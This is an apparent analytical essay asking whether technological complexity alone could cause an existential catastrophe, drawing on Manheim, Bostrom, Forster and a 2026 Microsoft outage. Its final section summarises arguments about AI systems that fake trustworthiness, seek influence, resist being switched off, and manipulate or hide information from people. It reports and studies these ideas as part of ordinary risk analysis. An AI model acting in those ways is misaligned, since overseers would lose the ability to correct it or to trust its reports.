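# Could Technological Complexity Alone Cause an Existential Catastrophe?

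## Stating the claim so that it can be judged

The complexity-alone claim is that an existential catastrophe could follow from the complexity of technology, even if every AI system did what its operators intended and nobody meant harm. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, a disaster from which humanity never recovers. The claim concerns the power grids, payment systems, supply chains and software that billions of people need every day. These systems depend on one another, and perhaps nobody understands them well enough to restart them if they all stopped. This danger is more diffuse than those that most writing on existential catastrophe deals with, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, which are easy to picture.

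The worry is usually stated more loosely. Carl Pabo, a molecular biophysicist who gave up a chair at MIT in 2001 to study the limits of human thought, wrote in Project Syndicate's *Escaping the Global Complexity Trap* that growing complexity "is creating a world that no one understands in detail". In the more recent *Human Thought, AI, and the Human Future*, he describes a mismatch between the mind's capacity and the complexity of the world people have built, a mismatch that advances in AI widen. Both statements may well be true, but neither is a forecast of catastrophe that anyone could check. Airlines, for example, work even though no single person understands one in detail. A checkable claim must include the predicted outcome, whose understanding falls short, and how that shortfall leads to the outcome.

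### What counts as an existential catastrophe

An existential catastrophe here means human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or a permanent loss of human influence over the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses nearly the same three endpoints. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord has a different third endpoint, an unrecoverable dystopia, which is "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". Dystopia and loss of influence overlap, but a permanent tyranny run by human beings would fit only the first, and a comfortable population that had lost all say over its future would fit only the second. Loss of influence suits a claim about technology better, because people cannot steer a system if they cannot predict what a change to it would do.

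Permanence is the hardest part of the definition to meet. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that two disasters with comparable losses can lead to very different futures if only one of them leaves knowledge and the capacity to rebuild intact. On their definitions, a disaster that killed billions would not count as extinction if anyone survived, and a collapse that lasted for centuries could still be recoverable. Handing decisions to machines does not count as a permanent loss of influence either, as long as people still have a realistic way to take those decisions back. Writers often leave out the condition of permanence. For example, a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University, calls the curtailing of human agency "a concrete existential risk" without adding that it would have to be irreversible.

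Philosophers still disagree about how to define existential catastrophe. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the options, which include defining it by how things actually turn out or by how far an event lowers the prospects at the time. Under the second definition, a collapse with a one in ten chance of being permanent might count as existential as soon as it happens. The endpoints above follow the first definition, so the collapse counts only if recovery never comes, and the one in ten expresses uncertainty about whether it will.

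### Complexity, understanding, fragility

Complexity means the number of parts in a system and the number and kind of dependencies among them. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon similarly defined a complex system, roughly, as one with a large number of parts "that interact in a nonsimple way". Complexity is different from size, since a gravel heap has many parts but almost no complexity.

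David Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* uses farming as an example. An efficient farm once needed a family to run it, a blacksmith to make ploughs and horseshoes, and animals to pull the plough. A modern farm needs satellite positioning, chips for its machinery and the factories that make them, an internet connection, and remote servers that process its data. It grows the same kind of thing but depends on far more, and many farms now share the same dependencies.

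Understanding a system here means being able to say correctly what it would do if conditions changed, and so being able to repair or replace it. Manheim imagines a dairy farm whose supply software runs on someone else's servers. If the servers go down, the farmer may not know what is in stock or what to order, and may be unable to feed the cows. While the software works, a farmer who knows only which button reorders the feed looks as competent as one who knows how much each animal eats, but only the second can carry on with pencil and paper when it fails.

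Fragility is a system's tendency to stop working after a shock that is small compared with the damage. Old strings of Christmas lights were fragile because one dead bulb darkened the whole string. Resilience is the ability to keep working through a shock or to recover afterwards, as when a farmer with a broken plough borrows a neighbour's. Manheim distinguishes resilience that engineers plan from resilience that emerges unplanned, as in ecosystems where several species can fill the same niche. Planned resilience covers the faults that the planners expected, so a spare tyre helps with a puncture but not with a flooded road.

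None of these definitions implies that a complex system is fragile. Manheim grants that modern computer networks are complex and not particularly fragile, because their designers built them to survive the loss of parts. Whether complexity tends to produce fragility is a question of fact, and anyone who uses the two words interchangeably is assuming that it does.

Misaligned goals, a term from a neighbouring debate, are goals an AI system pursues that differ from those its developers or users intended. In a mild case, the developers of a video service might want satisfied viewers while its recommendation system pursues hours watched. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the extreme case from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a superintelligent machine has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It removes humans because they might switch it off and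 because their bodies contain usable material.

Exponential technology is technology whose power or availability grows by a roughly constant percentage each year. Computing is the familiar example. At an illustrative 40 per cent a year, computing power doubles in about two years and grows 29-fold in ten. People use the term loosely. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) recounts the futurist Ray Kurzweil's argument that an exponential "law of accelerating returns" leads to a Singularity. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity, and growth at a constant percentage never reaches one. Brookings, the Washington think tank, writes more cautiously that improvements in AI "seemed to exhibit exponential growth" over a few years.

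Manheim borrows Daniel Schmachtenberger's distinction between existential risk from rivals armed with exponential technology and existential risk from the growing fragility of complex systems. This report concerns only the second. Fast growth can matter to it indirectly, if complexity grows faster than people's understanding.

### What "alone" leaves out

Sienicki and Sienicki list four ways in which an AI disaster could start: misaligned systems, harmful use by people, organisational failure, and competition that pushes firms to deploy unsafe products. The complexity-alone claim excludes the first two. It has to exclude misaligned systems explicitly, because a system can pursue the wrong goal without malice, as in the thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense. The claim keeps organisational failure and competition, since a firm can cut its testing budget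 to keep up with a rival without intending harm. AI may still be involved. For example, two control programs could each do exactly what their operators asked and still cause a blackout through the way they interact.

"Alone" could also mean that complexity needs no help from outside, and this claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, ordinary operation, growth and maintenance are enough to bring the system down without any outside shock. In the weak version, an ordinary shock, such as a solar storm or a software fault, destroys a complex society when a simpler one would have survived it. The shock is then also a cause, but it would not have been enough without the complexity.

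The boundary between the two versions is not perfectly sharp. A software fault that shuts down a hospital is external to the hospital but internal to the society that wrote the software. As a working rule, a case belongs to the weak version if someone can identify a particular event that started the trouble and that would have done little harm to a simpler society. A deliberate cyberattack belongs to neither version because somebody meant harm, although the same fragility would determine how much damage it did.

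The weak version can be stated using a formula from ordinary risk analysis. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, writes risk as R = H × E × V. H is the probability of the hazard, E (exposure) is the value of what is in its path, and V is the vulnerability of what is exposed. The sun is no more likely to produce a great solar storm today than it was in 1700, so H has not changed. V has changed because there was no power grid to lose in 1700. The weak version is the claim that complexity raises V for at least one ordinary hazard to the point where the loss becomes permanent.

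Even if complexity might cause an existential catastrophe, a simpler world could still be more dangerous on balance, because complexity lowers V for other hazards. For example, a region that trades with distant suppliers can survive a failed harvest that would once have starved it.

Most serious statements of the worry are versions of the weak one. Manheim's fragile world hypothesis is that continued technological development makes civilisation so fragile that collapse becomes almost certain. Manheim refers to "a shock sufficient for complete collapse", which fits the weak version. The hypothesis is much bolder than the complexity-alone claim, which is only that such a catastrophe could happen. Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that many smaller disruptions wear down resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse without recovery. This has nearly the same structure as the weak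 version, but the disruptions include disinformation and AI-assisted attacks, so evidence for the hypothesis is relevant here only if it concerns disruptions that nobody meant to be harmful.

### Five links

The claim can now be taken apart into five links.

1. Critical systems outgrow what their keepers understand.
2. This makes large, unforeseen failures likelier.
3. Such failures spread worldwide.
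4. The damage cannot be repaired.
5. None of this needs misaligned goals or malice.

The link about understanding concerns the people who run and repair a system. The public's ignorance of how the power grid works is neither new nor alarming. Useful evidence would show whether engineers can predict how a system will behave when conditions change, how long they take to find a fault, and whether either measure is getting worse.

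The claim that poor understanding leads to failure needs a different kind of evidence, because people can run a system safely for a long time without knowing why it works. Experiments can compare people who understand a system with people who merely operate it. Failure records can also help if they cover many years and are adjusted for growth in the number of systems.

Judging whether a failure could spread worldwide requires both mathematical models of how failures travel through networks of different shapes and maps of who actually depends on whom. Worldwide spread alone would not amount to an existential catastrophe, because a failure confined to one kind of service can reach every country and leave food, water and power running.

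Evidence about repair comes from past recoveries and from the spare parts, written knowledge and skilled people that survivors would have left. Sienicki and Sienicki rightly set a demanding standard for showing that a collapse would be permanent. A society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will, so the argument has to explain why recovery would stay out of reach. Extinction is even harder to establish, because people live in scattered places and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees.

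Unlike the other links, the one about goals and malice is a condition on the whole chain. Investigators determine whether it holds in each case by finding out what started the failure and what kept it going.

Evidence for one link does not carry over to the others, and extensive evidence about how often systems fail can change the final estimate less than a modest finding about recovery. For disasters that begin with a civilisation-scale catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki write the probability of an existential outcome as p × (1 − Q), where p is the probability of the catastrophe and Q is the probability of avoiding all three endpoints once it has happened. With invented figures of 10 per cent for p and 99 per cent for Q, the result is one in a thousand. New research on failures and their spread that doubled p would raise it to two in a thousand, while new research on recovery that lowered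 Q to 90 per cent would raise it to ten in a thousand.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the formula leaves out one route. People could gradually lose their influence over the future by delegating one decision after another, with no catastrophe along the way. In that case, the "failure" would be an arrangement that nobody can change anymore, and "repair" would mean taking back control.

### An outage is not an existential risk

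The most common error is treating a severe outage as evidence for the whole chain. Around midday US time on Thursday 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and Teams meetings, began to fail. According to ABC News' *Microsoft says services fully restored after hourslong global outage* (2026), the tracking site Downdetector had reports from 74 countries and territories within an hour. The outage hit governments, courts, health services, airlines and banks, and a judge in Manchester sent a jury home. CNA's *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026) reported that the disruption lasted more than 24 hours. In the same week, a ground stop led to the cancellation of more than 20,000 US flights and several banks had trouble. Raw Story's *'The machines are sick'* (2026) described Americans "wondering whether society is coming apart at the seams".

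The cause was an ordinary software defect, which an update in July had put into the servers that route traffic to Microsoft's services (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Microsoft's load tests missed it because they focused on weaker machines, and the defect did more harm on newer ones with more processor cores. It caused no trouble for over three months, until Teams shifted extra traffic onto these servers while an unrelated fault had taken nearly 14 per cent of their capacity out of service. Each server that froze passed its traffic to the next, which froze in turn, and within two hours more than 80 per cent were unresponsive.

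This is good evidence that a large failure can surprise the people who run a system, but telling whether such failures are becoming more likely would require measuring their rate over years. Columnist John Herrman, whose article Raw Story summarises, compared that week's alarm to the summer of 2001, when heavy news coverage convinced many Americans that shark attacks were surging, though experts said they were not.

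The outage spread inside Microsoft as a cascade, in which each failure causes the next. It reached customers as a common-mode failure, in which organizations such as a court and a bank go down together because they share a supplier. The outage was worldwide but not total. British police who could not receive crime reports online, for example, asked people with urgent requests to phone. Microsoft said that neither a cyberattack nor AI agents had played any part, which fits the condition about goals and malice.

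The repair of the outage counts against the claim, because engineers who had understood the system too poorly to foresee the failure still fixed it in about two days. Microsoft's automated recovery could not handle a failure this broad, and its usual method of undoing a change did not work quickly on a defect that was months old. The engineers wrote a new update that restored the code's old behaviour, and on Saturday the company announced that service was fully back.

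Microsoft's engineers made their repairs while the electricity and phones were working, so their success shows that people can fix one broken system when the others are still running. It would also be a mistake to infer from an email outage that they could do so with the other systems down.

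## Setting out the strongest argument for the claim

The strongest argument that technological complexity alone could cause an existential catastrophe is the one behind the fragile world hypothesis. It combines several older ideas about people who depend on machines they cannot fully understand or control.

### Earlier versions of the idea

E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909) contains most of the argument. People live underground in separate rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, light and conversation. Each worker knows one job, and since the designers died nobody has "understood the monster as a whole". Defects appear in the music, the fruit and the bath water, and people complain and then get used to them. They have already given up the respirators that let them visit the surface. When beds stop arriving all over the world, the committee in charge of repairs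 admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs mending. Later the communication system fails everywhere without warning, followed by light and air, though nobody has sabotaged anything. The story does not end in extinction, because a dying character insists that other people are alive on the surface. As fiction, it can show only that the idea is coherent.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener added the problem of speed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) granted that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but warned that they might do so only after it has acted. If a bottle factory runs automatically at full output, its owner may go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot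 stand, because the brain receives no information about the body's position. Even with an off switch, an operator without timely information would not know when to press it. Wiener also warned against giving a machine the wrong purpose, a separate danger that the bottle factory partly illustrates.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described how "small, individually sensible advances" can add up to great danger (Joy, 2000). He also wrote that changes to a complex system cascade in ways that are hard to predict. But he mainly feared robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines that copy themselves, so most of the essay is about particular dangerous technologies. Its passage on dependence is a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, in which Joy saw "some merit". Kaczynski argued that people would hand decisions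 to machines because the machines decide better, until turning them off "would amount to suicide". In that scenario, people would lose influence over the future without any collapse.

*Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a page on Schmachtenberger's site Civilization Emerging, traces all human-made catastrophic risks to his two sources of existential risk, rivalry and growing fragility. It calls these "generator functions", or underlying processes. It argues that the systems people build cannot repair themselves and become more fragile until they collapse. *Critical Factors*, a companion page on the same site, adds that the more fragile a system is, the smaller the shock needed to make it collapse. It also calls a great solar storm "almost definitely existential" as things stand. Neither page offers evidence or explains why people could not recover.

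Pabo treats complexity as a burden that sellers of technology impose on everyone else, much like pollution. Pabo's *Tech is making our lives complex* (2020), a reprint of the Project Syndicate essay, includes in this burden both direct damage and the time and attention that new problems take up. For example, one group of refrigerants caused the ozone hole, and some of their replacements turned out to be dangerous greenhouse gases. Pabo's *How Complexity Threatens the Social Contract* describes a "complexity trap" in which new problems arrive faster than society can solve the old ones. If twelve arrive each year and people solve ten, the backlog grows by two a year. A growing backlog isn't necessarily a catastrophe, though, because the unsolved problems could all be minor.

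### From Bostrom's urn to a fragile world

These writers do not explain why complexity would keep growing after it becomes unsafe. Manheim's explanation starts from Nick Bostrom's picture of technological risk.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". People have not yet drawn one, which he attributes to luck. If it had been possible to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a few destructive people could have ruined most of the world's cities.

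Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, which is roughly the world's present one, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime or reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. By devastation Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. That is far short of an existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calls a rough opposite the "Friendly World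 Hypothesis", on which people are extremely unlikely ever to acquire the means to cause such devastation.

Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a single invention that destroys civilisation. Manheim argues that an urn with no black balls could still be deadly, because the white and grey balls, which are beneficial and mixed inventions, can together make civilisation fragile. He replaces the urn with a robot that explores a landscape for rewards. The robot can fall into traps that are already there, which correspond to Bostrom's dangers, but it can also dig so deep that the ground falls in on it. Even a proof that no single invention could destroy civilisation would therefore not show that civilisation was safe.

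This is the reasoning behind the fragile world hypothesis, which holds that the possibility of a large enough shock eventually "approaches certainty". An earlier draft, *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018), describes more clearly how smaller and smaller shocks would become enough to cause complete collapse. Suppose that today only a once-in-1,000-years storm could bring civilisation down, but that one day a once-in-50-years storm could. With no change in the weather, the yearly risk of collapse would have risen from 0.1 to 2 per cent, and the risk within a century from about 10 to 87 per cent.

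Bostrom's list of vulnerabilities includes a similar case, which he calls Type-2b. A great many people each have a reason to do something slightly damaging, and the combined damage is devastating. His example is a much worse version of global warming. Fragility may be harder to notice than warming, because a fragile system can work perfectly until a shock arrives.

### Why systems would become more fragile

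Manheim makes three assumptions about individual systems.

The first premise is that greater efficiency will keep reducing resilience in at least one critical system, such as farming, communication or transport. Programmers, for example, often replace several pieces of code that do the same job with one shared piece. This makes the software easier to maintain and probably reduces the number of bugs, but any bug in the shared piece affects everything that uses it. Engineers also keep only as many backups as their planned level of reliability requires. Manheim grants that there are exceptions, such as spreading a computation over many machines so that it survives the loss of some, which can improve both efficiency and robustness.

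He also assumes that society will never have so much to spare that robustness becomes easy to provide. This assumption would fail in "Paretotopia", a future described by the technologist Eric Drexler in which resources grow faster than demand and people can easily maintain spare capacity. It would hold in a future described by the economist Robin Hanson, in which simulated human minds compete so hard that they use up any surplus.

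The assumption Manheim considers most important is that fragility is hard to see in advance. If engineers could easily find weak points, they could protect only those and would not need general resilience. Manheim suggests in his 2018 draft that computer simulation might make weak points easy to find.

Even when people can see a risk, the companies that run critical systems have too little reason to pay for reducing it. Suppose a backup costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a ruinous failure by one in a thousand. A company with $1 billion to lose gains an average of $1 million a year from the backup, so the company does not buy it. If the failure would cost everyone else another $49 billion, the backup is worth $50 million a year to society. In this respect, resilience is a public good, like clean air. Nielsen makes the same point about safety in general and suggests taxing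 technologies for the harm they do to others. Making companies liable for the damage would only partly solve the problem, because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

This is a good argument that companies spend too little on resilience, but it does not show that fragility is increasing. A society could underspend to the same degree for centuries and face the same small risk every year. The risk grows only if the dangers grow faster than the spending. Manheim supports this with examples of growing dependence, but does not give a measured trend.

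### How fragility would lead to collapse

Systems can be fragile without civilisation collapsing, so Manheim adds three preconditions.

People cannot return to simpler systems. Companies throw away old equipment and scrap the production lines that made it, and old techniques disappear when the workers who know them leave. Old software often runs only on an emulator, a program that imitates an old computer but needs a new one to run. In an example from the 2018 draft, a network's program for transmitting data needs a second program to find the route, and engineers can set up the second only by using the first. If the network stopped, engineers would need earlier versions of both programs to restart it, and they would usually send these over the network. They could post copies instead, as long as the post and the telephones did not depend on the same network.

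But people can sometimes recover without returning to old systems. Microsoft's engineers, for example, ended the November 2026 outage with a new update. So the precondition has to rule out new repairs as well as a return to old systems.

Failures must also be rare enough for complexity to build up well beyond the safe level. Serious security flaws, for example, can go unnoticed for years and through many versions of a program. By the time a dangerous weakness is discovered, Manheim writes, civilisation may be "4 or 5 steps past" the point where it was safe, and unable to restore earlier systems in time.

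Finally, failures must cascade or have a common cause. Manheim accepts that several large systems are very unlikely to fail together by coincidence. If three services are each down independently for one week in a hundred, all three will be down together for one week in a million, or about once in 19,000 years. If all three depend on a supplier that is down for one week in a hundred, they will fail together about once every two years.

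Companies may not know that they share a supplier. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which the tsunami had shut down. Products can also share a weakness without sharing a supplier. Spectre, a set of security flaws in computer processors, affected chips from different manufacturers because they used the same general technique for working faster. These cases show that hidden common causes exist, but neither came close to causing a collapse of civilisation.

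### Why moderate safety spending might make things worse

Manheim also argues that companies can make the eventual failure larger by spending a moderate amount on safety. This spending prevents many small failures but not the rare large ones. Small failures are useful because they reveal hidden dependencies and lead people to pay for repairs. Without them, engineers keep adding to a system whose weaknesses they have not found. In the 2018 draft, Manheim calls the result a "complexity overhang" and describes the rarity of failures as "itself a vulnerability".

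Suppose the number of dependencies in a system grows by 7 per cent a year, the damage from a failure is proportional to that number, and people cut the system back to its original size after each failure. If failures come every five years, the system grows to 1.4 times its original size before each one. If safety spending extends the interval to 50 years, it grows to 29 times its original size. One large failure then replaces ten small ones and does about twice as much damage as all ten together. Society may also find it much harder to recover from a single huge loss.

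That result depends on people simplifying the system after each failure. If they only repair the fault and keep building, frequent failures don't limit complexity either. People also have to take the warnings seriously, whereas in *The Machine Stops* small failures are common and everyone learns to live with them. Engineers can also find weaknesses without waiting for failures, for example by deliberately switching off part of a system to see what happens. The argument is therefore a reason to look harder for hidden weaknesses, but not a reason to spend less on safety.

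The largest gap in the argument concerns what happens after the collapse. In the 2018 draft, Manheim says that a complexity overhang alone is "insufficient to create existential risks". Even if food supplies collapsed almost completely, some self-sufficient group would probably survive. He replies that the collapse would probably be slow enough to cause shortages, and that in a connected world desperate people would find such groups and attack them. This may be true, but it makes deliberate violence part of the reason that nobody recovers from the collapse that complexity caused. The published paper omits this passage and concludes that there is a growing risk of "global catastrophe", which is a weaker claim.

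### Testing the word "inevitable"

Manheim suggests that collapse could be inevitable. Whether it is depends on how the yearly risk changes over time. If the yearly risk *r* stays constant, the chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. With an invented yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the chance of collapse is 63 per cent over 1,000 years and more than 99 per cent over 5,000. If the risk starts at 0.1 per cent and doubles every century, as it might in a world that was becoming more fragile, the chance is about 50 per cent within 300 years and 96 per cent within 500.

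However, any other danger with a constant yearly risk, such as an asteroid impact, is also nearly certain to strike eventually. A risk that rises over time would set the fragile world hypothesis apart.

Now suppose that the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent and halves every century. The yearly risks add up to 0.1 over the first century, 0.05 over the second, 0.025 over the third, and so on. The total over all time is only 0.2, so the chance that a collapse ever happens is about 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18 per cent. More than half of that falls in the first century. If the risk declines smoothly at the same pace instead of in steps, the chance is about 13 per cent.

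Collapse can be certain in the long run even if the yearly risk keeps falling, because the risk may fall too slowly. Suppose that the risk in year *t* is 1/(1,000 + *t*), which falls from just below 0.1 per cent in the first year to 0.05 per cent after 1,000 years. The chance of surviving *n* years is then 1,000/(1,000 + *n*), which is a half after 1,000 years, a tenth after 9,000 and eventually close to zero. In general, collapse is certain in the long run if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. If that sum is finite and no single year brings certain collapse, there is some chance that it never happens.

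So calling collapse "inevitable" assumes that people won't reduce the risk quickly enough. Manheim allows for the possibility that they will when he writes that fragility leads to collapse by default "without strong forces pushing in the opposite direction". An 18 per cent chance of losing civilisation for good would be terrible, even though the loss would be far from inevitable.

### What would count against the hypothesis

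Manheim says the hypothesis would be false if any of his three assumptions about individual systems failed. New technologies might come to favour robustness in every critical field, resources might become so plentiful that systems could easily be made robust, or people might learn to find weaknesses before they caused failures. The hypothesis could therefore be proved false, but the assumption about efficiency is hard to refute in practice, because a critic has to show that new technologies favour robustness in every critical system, without a single exception.

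The argument about rare failures creates a further difficulty, because a defender can count either outcome as support. Frequent failures look like evidence of fragility, and a long period without failures can be treated as a sign that complexity is building up unnoticed. Suppose someone gives the hypothesis a 50 per cent chance of being true, and thinks a decade without a major failure is 90 per cent likely if it is true and 95 per cent likely if it is false. After such a decade, their estimate should fall only to 49 per cent, so the decade is hardly evidence either way.

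If complexity is building up dangerously, failures should become more damaging, even if they become rarer, and recovery from similar shocks should take longer. Hidden shared suppliers should also become more common. If systems kept growing more complex for several decades while failures became both rarer and less damaging, that would count against the hypothesis. A defender could reply that the great failure has not come yet, but could say the same after any record.

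### How the remedies differ

Bostrom considers four general ways to protect a vulnerable world. They would not all help with a fragile one.

| Measure | Bostrom, against a black ball | Manheim, against fragility |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict technological development | Useful for particular dangerous technologies, but a general halt is unrealistic | Could reduce the risk greatly |
| Change people's motives | Only partial protection | Does not reduce the risk |
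| Police people before they act | Needed against individuals who could cause mass destruction | Does not reduce the risk |
| Strengthen global governance | Needed when states have reasons not to cooperate | Could reduce the risk greatly |

The clearest difference is in policing. Bostrom imagines a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers watch for suspicious behaviour. He estimates this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The surveillance might catch someone building a bomb, but it would do nothing about carmakers who unknowingly depend on one pigment factory, because nobody there is doing anything wrong. It would also be another complex worldwide system, and its failure would be a further danger if public safety came to depend on it.

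Stopping all new technology would prevent further complexity, but Bostrom thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Manheim wants research funders to choose in a similar way, but also to consider how each technology affects the systems around it. They should invest in technologies that add resilience, and think harder about how the others could fail. Funders could then have reason to be cautious even about an invention that is harmless by itself.

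Pabo similarly proposes "gating mechanisms", which would include checks on a technology's risks at key points in its development. But if fragility is hard to see, as the argument assumes, reviewers will miss some of the most important dangers. Pabo says that it is unreasonable to expect experts to foresee all the effects of their work. This is a reason to also keep some general protection, such as spare capacity and different ways of doing the same job, which can help even when nobody has predicted the failure.

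## Telling a complexity catastrophe from one caused by misaligned goals

Most writing about existential risk from AI concerns machines with the wrong goals. That danger is easy to confuse with a catastrophe caused by complexity alone, because in both, people end up depending on systems they cannot control. Several well-known accounts of slow catastrophe mix the two. They support the complexity-alone claim only if the disaster would still happen with nothing wrong in the machines' goals.

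### The argument from misaligned goals

The argument begins with very capable AI systems that pursue goals, meaning that they plan ahead and find another way when something blocks them. Companies already sell AI agents that carry out long tasks in this way.

The next step in the argument is that some of these systems will have goals their developers did not intend. Developers adjust a modern AI repeatedly until its behaviour scores well, rather than programming its goals directly, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) warns that a system that wanted influence for its own sake would also score well, because scoring well is how a system gains influence. If developers then favour systems that seem trustworthy, they reward the appearance of trustworthiness, whether or not it is real. Greater intelligence would not necessarily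 help. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that a system can combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal.

Bostrom's second thesis, "instrumental convergence", explains why such a system would seek power. Systems with very different goals have reasons to do the same few things, such as gathering resources and preventing anyone from switching them off. Kasirzadeh retells an example in which an AI whose only task is to prove a mathematical conjecture takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. If a system like this is more capable than the people trying to stop it, they lose control permanently.

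Critics have challenged both of Bostrom's theses. Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Training changes a system gradually, so the system might acquire roughly the right goals before it is able to fake them.

The argument that misaligned goals could cause a catastrophe does not depend on complexity. A hostile AI could in principle take over a society whose technology everyone understood, although, as Kasirzadeh notes, dense connections between systems would help it spread its influence.

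### A sorting test

We can tell the two kinds of catastrophe apart by imagining that every AI in a scenario does exactly what its operators want. If the catastrophe no longer happens, the scenario depends on misaligned goals. If it still happens, we can also imagine that no one in the scenario means harm. If the catastrophe happens even then, the scenario meets the claim's condition that neither misaligned goals nor malice is needed.

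The first replacement changes only the machines' goals. The new AI can still contain faults, as Microsoft's servers did in November 2026, because the claim allows ordinary faults as shocks. The operators can still be short-sighted or locked in competition. A fishing fleet of obedient robot boats could still overfish the sea because each owner wants a bigger catch.

The fishing fleet example also shows that a disaster can still happen after both replacements and have little to do with complexity. If the owners know exactly how many fish are left and overfish anyway, the cause is competition. To support the claim that complexity alone could cause a catastrophe, a scenario must also depend on there being too many parts and connections for people to follow.

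### Four accounts under the test

Christiano describes a slow catastrophe, but most of it depends on misaligned goals. In the first part, AI makes institutions much better at reaching targets that are easy to measure. A police force that wants less crime gets fewer reported crimes instead, because its systems hide information and suppress complaints. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that they influence the world. People grow richer for a while, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the second part, influence-seeking systems make themselves useful until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once. A war or natural disaster then starts a chain of failures.

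Christiano says both parts would happen if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its operators want. With obedient AI, the police systems would prevent crime and the influence-seekers would not exist. But a version of each part could still happen. A police chief who cared only about the published figures could use obedient AI to improve them without preventing crime. A severe shock could also put many automated systems in conditions they weren't trained for, causing them to fail one after another without any of them seeking influence. Christiano accepts that the immediate results might be hard to distinguish from the breakdown of any other complex and brittle system.

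In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down resilience until a trigger causes collapse. This does not require misaligned goals, but its main illustration depends on malice. In this "perfect storm", set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos have made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals steal people's identities by hacking internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators. Attackers then use AI to black out power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse, people riot, AI errors spread the disruption to hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

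Removing the attackers would prevent this catastrophe, but making AI obedient would not, because the attackers' AI already does what they want. A solar storm could cause the blackouts instead, but it would strike a much healthier society, since propagandists and criminals did much of the earlier damage. Mass unemployment, unstable automated trading and ordinary AI errors would remain, but the scenario gives no reason to think these would be enough. One objection is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers it by pointing to how closely connected the modern world is, with COVID-19 as the example. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread worldwide, but countries recovered from it.

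*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies large-scale harms from AI by who is responsible for them. In one of its six types, no single institution is responsible because many separate groups built the systems involved. The paper's real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from various companies reacted to one another and took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. People later reversed the damage. Its hypothetical example is an algorithm that predicts whether someone will be arrested. Employers reject people with high scores, some of the unemployed steal to meet basic needs, and police who use the same algorithm arrest more of them, making it even harder for them to find work. The employers and the police both get the predictions they asked for. These two cases survive both replacements, but neither comes close to an existential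 catastrophe.

The "production web" story describes an existential catastrophe. Software takes over management and then engineering, and companies that insist on human workers fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, freight and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, until they can run without any human input. At first living standards rise. Later the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people cannot stop them because everyone depends on these companies for basic needs.

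The test gives a mixed result here. Critch and Russell write that the companies' objectives turn out to be "misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being", and an AI that did exactly what a company's owners wanted would presumably not use up the air they breathe. But one owner may be unable to prevent this, because a company that holds back loses its customers to rivals, so this part of the story could happen even with obedient AI. Obedient AI would rule out the armed conflict between people and companies that Critch and Russell describe as a possible ending, because each company would stop when its owners told it to. The owners might still be afraid to give the order if the same companies supplied everyone's food. Critch and Russell compare this dependence to that of ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up protecting the trees.

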